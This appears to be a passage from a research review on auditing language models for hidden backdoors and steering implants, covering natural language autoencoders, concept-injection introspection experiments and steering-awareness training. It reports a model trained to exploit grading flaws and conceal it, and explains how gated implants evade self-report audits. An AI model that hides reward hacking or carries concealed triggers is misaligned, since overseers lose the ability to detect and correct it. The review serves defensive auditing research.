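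A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse, but the training does not check whether the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that the descriptions often contain invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the prompt. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

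They tested the method on a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game. This model was trained on invented documents about a research paper that lists 52 flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. It then learned to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an AI auditor had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited grading flaws it had learned about in training.

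According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a description that linked the added chocolate to known biases in grading systems. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

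This audit was not completely blind, because the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for these biases. A version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the grading system behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, and the method takes a lot of compute because each activation needs a description of up to about 500 tokens.

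The hidden motive also influenced many ordinary answers, and the descriptions sometimes mentioned it even when the prompt was a general question. When a backdoor's gate is closed, there is much less to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other tools can detect the trigger.

Results on behaviours that nobody planted are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary models and asked an AI agent to predict which changes to the prompt would alter them. In one case, a model misdescribed a short function, and renaming the function's parameters almost eliminated the mistake. The agent's predictions were no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone.

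Like the search for a trigger, this task requires the agent to work out which part of a prompt causes a behaviour. The tools' output usually referred to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

### How the behaviours got into the models

*ToxScreen*, *AuditBench*, *Pando* and the 2025 game all used training to implant the hidden behaviours. Their results therefore do not show how well an audit would detect a steering component or a direct edit to the weights.

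Some of the successful tools depend on text the model was trained on. Letting the model write the user's messages worked because it was trained on conversations with such users, and the descriptions of the grading flaws drew on its training documents. A model edited with SteerEdit has no such documents or conversations to reproduce. Trying tokens as possible triggers should work better on such a model, since it requires only a working trigger and, for a steering component, the code that applies the component.

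The Lazarus study is a partial exception, because its AI auditors examined directly edited models without knowing about the attack. But they only had to judge whether someone had edited each model, so their detection rates do not measure how often they could find the trigger.

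## Asking a model whether its activations were changed

An auditor could also ask the model whether anything has interfered with its activations. In late 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced concept injection, a way to check such answers. The experimenter adds the vector for a known concept, such as bread, to the residual stream, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The experimenter can then compare the model's answer with the concept that was added.

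### Hits and false alarms

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for each of 50 random words:

v = h after "Tell me about [word]" − mean of h after the same request with other words

A prompt told the model that researchers might inject thoughts. The vector was active while the model read the final question and wrote its answer. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the concept's name. Without the last condition, the steering could make a model write about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

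Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one, so its false-positive rate is probably below 3%. Weak injections usually produced a denial, and strong ones produced garbled text or answers dominated by the injected concept. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied any injection but added that the ocean remained calm.

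*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test with 500 concepts on Gemma-3-27B, an open model. The model reported about 39% of injections at strength 4 and 10.8% at strength 2, counting reports whether or not they named the concept. It reported injections most often when they were in the middle layers. It was better at naming the concept when the injection was in late layers, where the vector affects the next word more directly.

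The false-positive rate is measured in trials where nothing is injected, so it cannot depend on the layer or strength of an injection. It depends on the model's training and on the question. The version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection in 42.3% of these trials, about as often as in trials with one, so its answers could not be used to detect injections.

Models are better at reporting that something is odd than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often reported an injection and then guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". Some models neither report the injection nor identify it. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's criteria in a search across several layers and injection strengths.

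### Reasons to think the ability is real

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. This is evidence that steering does not simply make the model say "yes" more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims an injection because the vector makes it more likely to mention the concept and the claim gives it a way to do so. When told that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the model still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

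*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also examined the computation behind the reports. In Gemma, many features in the layers just after the injection respond to additions in different directions. Together they suppress later features that otherwise push the answer towards "no". When the researchers reset those later features to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

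A single "yes" direction cannot explain all of this. If the answer depended only on how far the activations had moved along one direction, a vector and its opposite could not both produce a "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and steered from the first concept to the second, and then the reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported a change both times.

### Other explanations

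Lindsey's control counted "yes" answers, which can hide a change in the model's confidence. *Introspection or Entropy* instead measured the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Suppose that an injection shrinks all log-odds by 60%:

| Question | Log-odds before | Chance of "yes" before | Log-odds after | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −4 | 1.8% |
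| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 4.7% | −1.2 | 23% |

The injection has made the model less certain about both questions, but only the second shows an obvious rise in "yes" answers. Across 14 open models, the average shift was almost the same for the detection question as for factual ones, though individual models differed strongly in both directions. When the experimenter reversed the factual questions so that the right answer was "yes", strong preferences for "yes" also tended to weaken.

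Shrinking the log-odds towards zero cannot be the whole explanation, because it cannot raise the chance of "yes" above 50%, and Gemma-3-27B reported an injection of "trees" 97% of the time.

A model might also name the right concept only because the active vector makes that word likely. To distinguish this from introspection, *Introspection or Entropy* asked models whether a particular concept had been injected, and compared cases where that concept matched the injected one with cases where it didn't. No model showed a significant difference. A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) objected that the vector was still active while the models answered. *Latent Introspection* injected the concept only during the first turn of a conversation and switched it off before asking, so steering during the answer cannot explain its results. An open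 Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected 0.3% of these injections, but 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how such introspection could work.

A third possibility is that the models react to anything unusual, including odd text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input. With backdoors, a rare trigger phrase is odd text, so a model might report something unusual when the phrase appears even if nobody had implanted anything.

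Training can also hide a model's real ability to detect changes to its activations, because chat models learn to deny having thoughts. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, Derek Shiller reviews the year's research and repeats the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can account for much of the apparent success. The review also examines how a model's trained denials of having mental states affect its accuracy. Shiller assumes that ordinary training should not be expected to produce introspection, and so places the burden of proof on those who claim to have found it. Outsiders cannot test the most promising models, such as Claude, in the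 same way, and Shiller wants the companies to show that their models really differ.

If a model reliably reports changes to its activations, an auditor can use those reports without settling whether they amount to introspection. But how the model detects changes determines which errors it is prone to. A model that responds to any disturbance could report a change when it has only been given an unusual prompt, while one that responds only to certain directions could miss an implant that uses a different direction.

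### Training models to report steering

Models report changes to their activations much more often if they are trained to do so. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on injections of 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, the models reported at most 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, the rate ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported an injection on clean inputs.

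The trained models generalised well to new concepts, but less well to vectors calculated in new ways. The table compares several methods, with all vectors scaled to the same length. Similarity means cosine similarity to the vector the training method would have produced.

| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity | Injections reported |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
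| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The training helps explain the last row. One eighth of the examples contained random vectors, and the models learned to answer "no" to them. This prevents false alarms from meaningless noise, but an auditor looking for tampering would want to know about any unexpected addition. The method may still work on SteerEdit's vector, which also comes from a difference of averages. But that vector represents compliance, while most of the training concepts can be named in a word, so the method needs to be tested on it separately.

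Being able to report steering did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended answer more often than the originals, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which did not count as the intended answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent.

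The training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. With a vector that promotes compliance, the trained version complied 32 to 36 points more often than the original at every steering strength. General ability declined too, most of all in Gemma 2 9B, whose score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the added weights down to 90% raised that score to 33.2% without reducing detection.

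*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tried a smaller change, a single trained vector that is always added to Gemma's activations. It raised the detection rate on 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points, again without false alarms. The researchers think it mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects. The vectors for the new concepts were made the same way as those used in training, so the result is only weak evidence that the model would detect other kinds of vectors.

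### When the gate is closed

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew when a vector was active and asked about it immediately or soon after. An auditor who suspects a conditional implant does not know the trigger. If the prompt contains only the auditor's question, the gate of a runtime implant stays closed, so the model is exactly as likely to answer "yes" as the untampered model. Better questions or more training in self-report cannot change this. When SteerEdit and Lazarus work as intended, the likelihood of a "yes" is also nearly the same as for the untampered model.

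The auditor could instead add the question to many ordinary prompts and hope that some contain the trigger. In the earlier example of a service with ten triggered prompts among 10 million a day, a 20% hit rate would catch two. Lindsey's 100 clean trials cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 3%, which would add 300,000 false alarms a day.

The wording of the question also affects the model's answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 trials with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. An auditor gets better answers by describing the suspected tampering first, but this requires some idea of what to look for.

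A vector without a gate is easier to detect this way, because it is active when the auditor asks. But a user who has installed a steering plugin already knows that it adds a vector to the activations. They need to know what the vector does, and models are bad at identifying its content.

Even when the prompt contains the trigger, the implant can change the model's answer. A refusal vector could make the model decline the question or deny any interference. A vector that suppresses refusals could make a "yes" more likely, since Gemma made more false claims of injection after its refusal direction was removed. A "yes" from a model with such an implant might therefore reflect only a weaker tendency to deny interference.

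The implant's position also limits what the model can report. The circuit in Gemma needs several layers after the injection to turn a disturbance into a report. Lazarus acts in the last feed-forward block, whose output is used directly to choose the next token. The change can reach the rest of the model only through the token just written, which anyone with the transcript can also read.

More generally, a model may have no access to the computation that produces a hidden behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report only a privileged set of its internal representations, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. A gate could sit entirely in the automatic part. Gemma 3 12B could not reliably report its fixed-vector backdoor, which is a reason to take this possibility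 seriously.

Self-report should also be compared with other auditing methods. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do using the same amount of computation or less. The same standard is useful for audits. An auditor with the weights and recorded activations can recompute each layer's output and find exactly what was added at runtime, and natural language autoencoders can describe activations without asking the model about them. Self-report is most attractive when the auditor can only send messages, but then the auditor can't check the answer against the activations.

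### A test on a conditional implant

A direct test would ask the same question of an original model and a copy with a conditional implant, with and without the trigger. The original is needed because the trigger may look odd to any model. Suppose that the models report interference at these rates:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 6% |
| Model with the implant | 1% | 15% |

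The trigger's wording alone accounts for a rise of five points, so the implant's own contribution is

(15 − 1) − (6 − 1) = 9 percentage points

The experimenters should also measure log-odds and include factual questions, in case the implant only makes the model less certain. To test whether the reports depend on the hidden behaviour, they could compare the implant with a second one that has the same gate but a harmless concept vector of equal length. If only the harmful version raises the rate of reports, the behaviour itself is probably changing the answer.

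In a stricter version, the model would read two passages that both contain the trigger. The experimenters would let the implant act during only one, switch it off, and then ask which passage the implant had affected. For a weight edit, they could process the other passage with the original weights. Both passages look equally odd, so the model can't answer from the text alone, and a general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help. Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 200 pairs, a score above about 57% would be unlikely to occur by chance.

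The test should cover runtime vectors, SteerEdit and Lazarus separately, using behaviours that were not included in any self-report training. Comparing the model's answers with a linear probe trained on the same examples and tested on the same passages would show whether asking the model adds anything to reading its activations.
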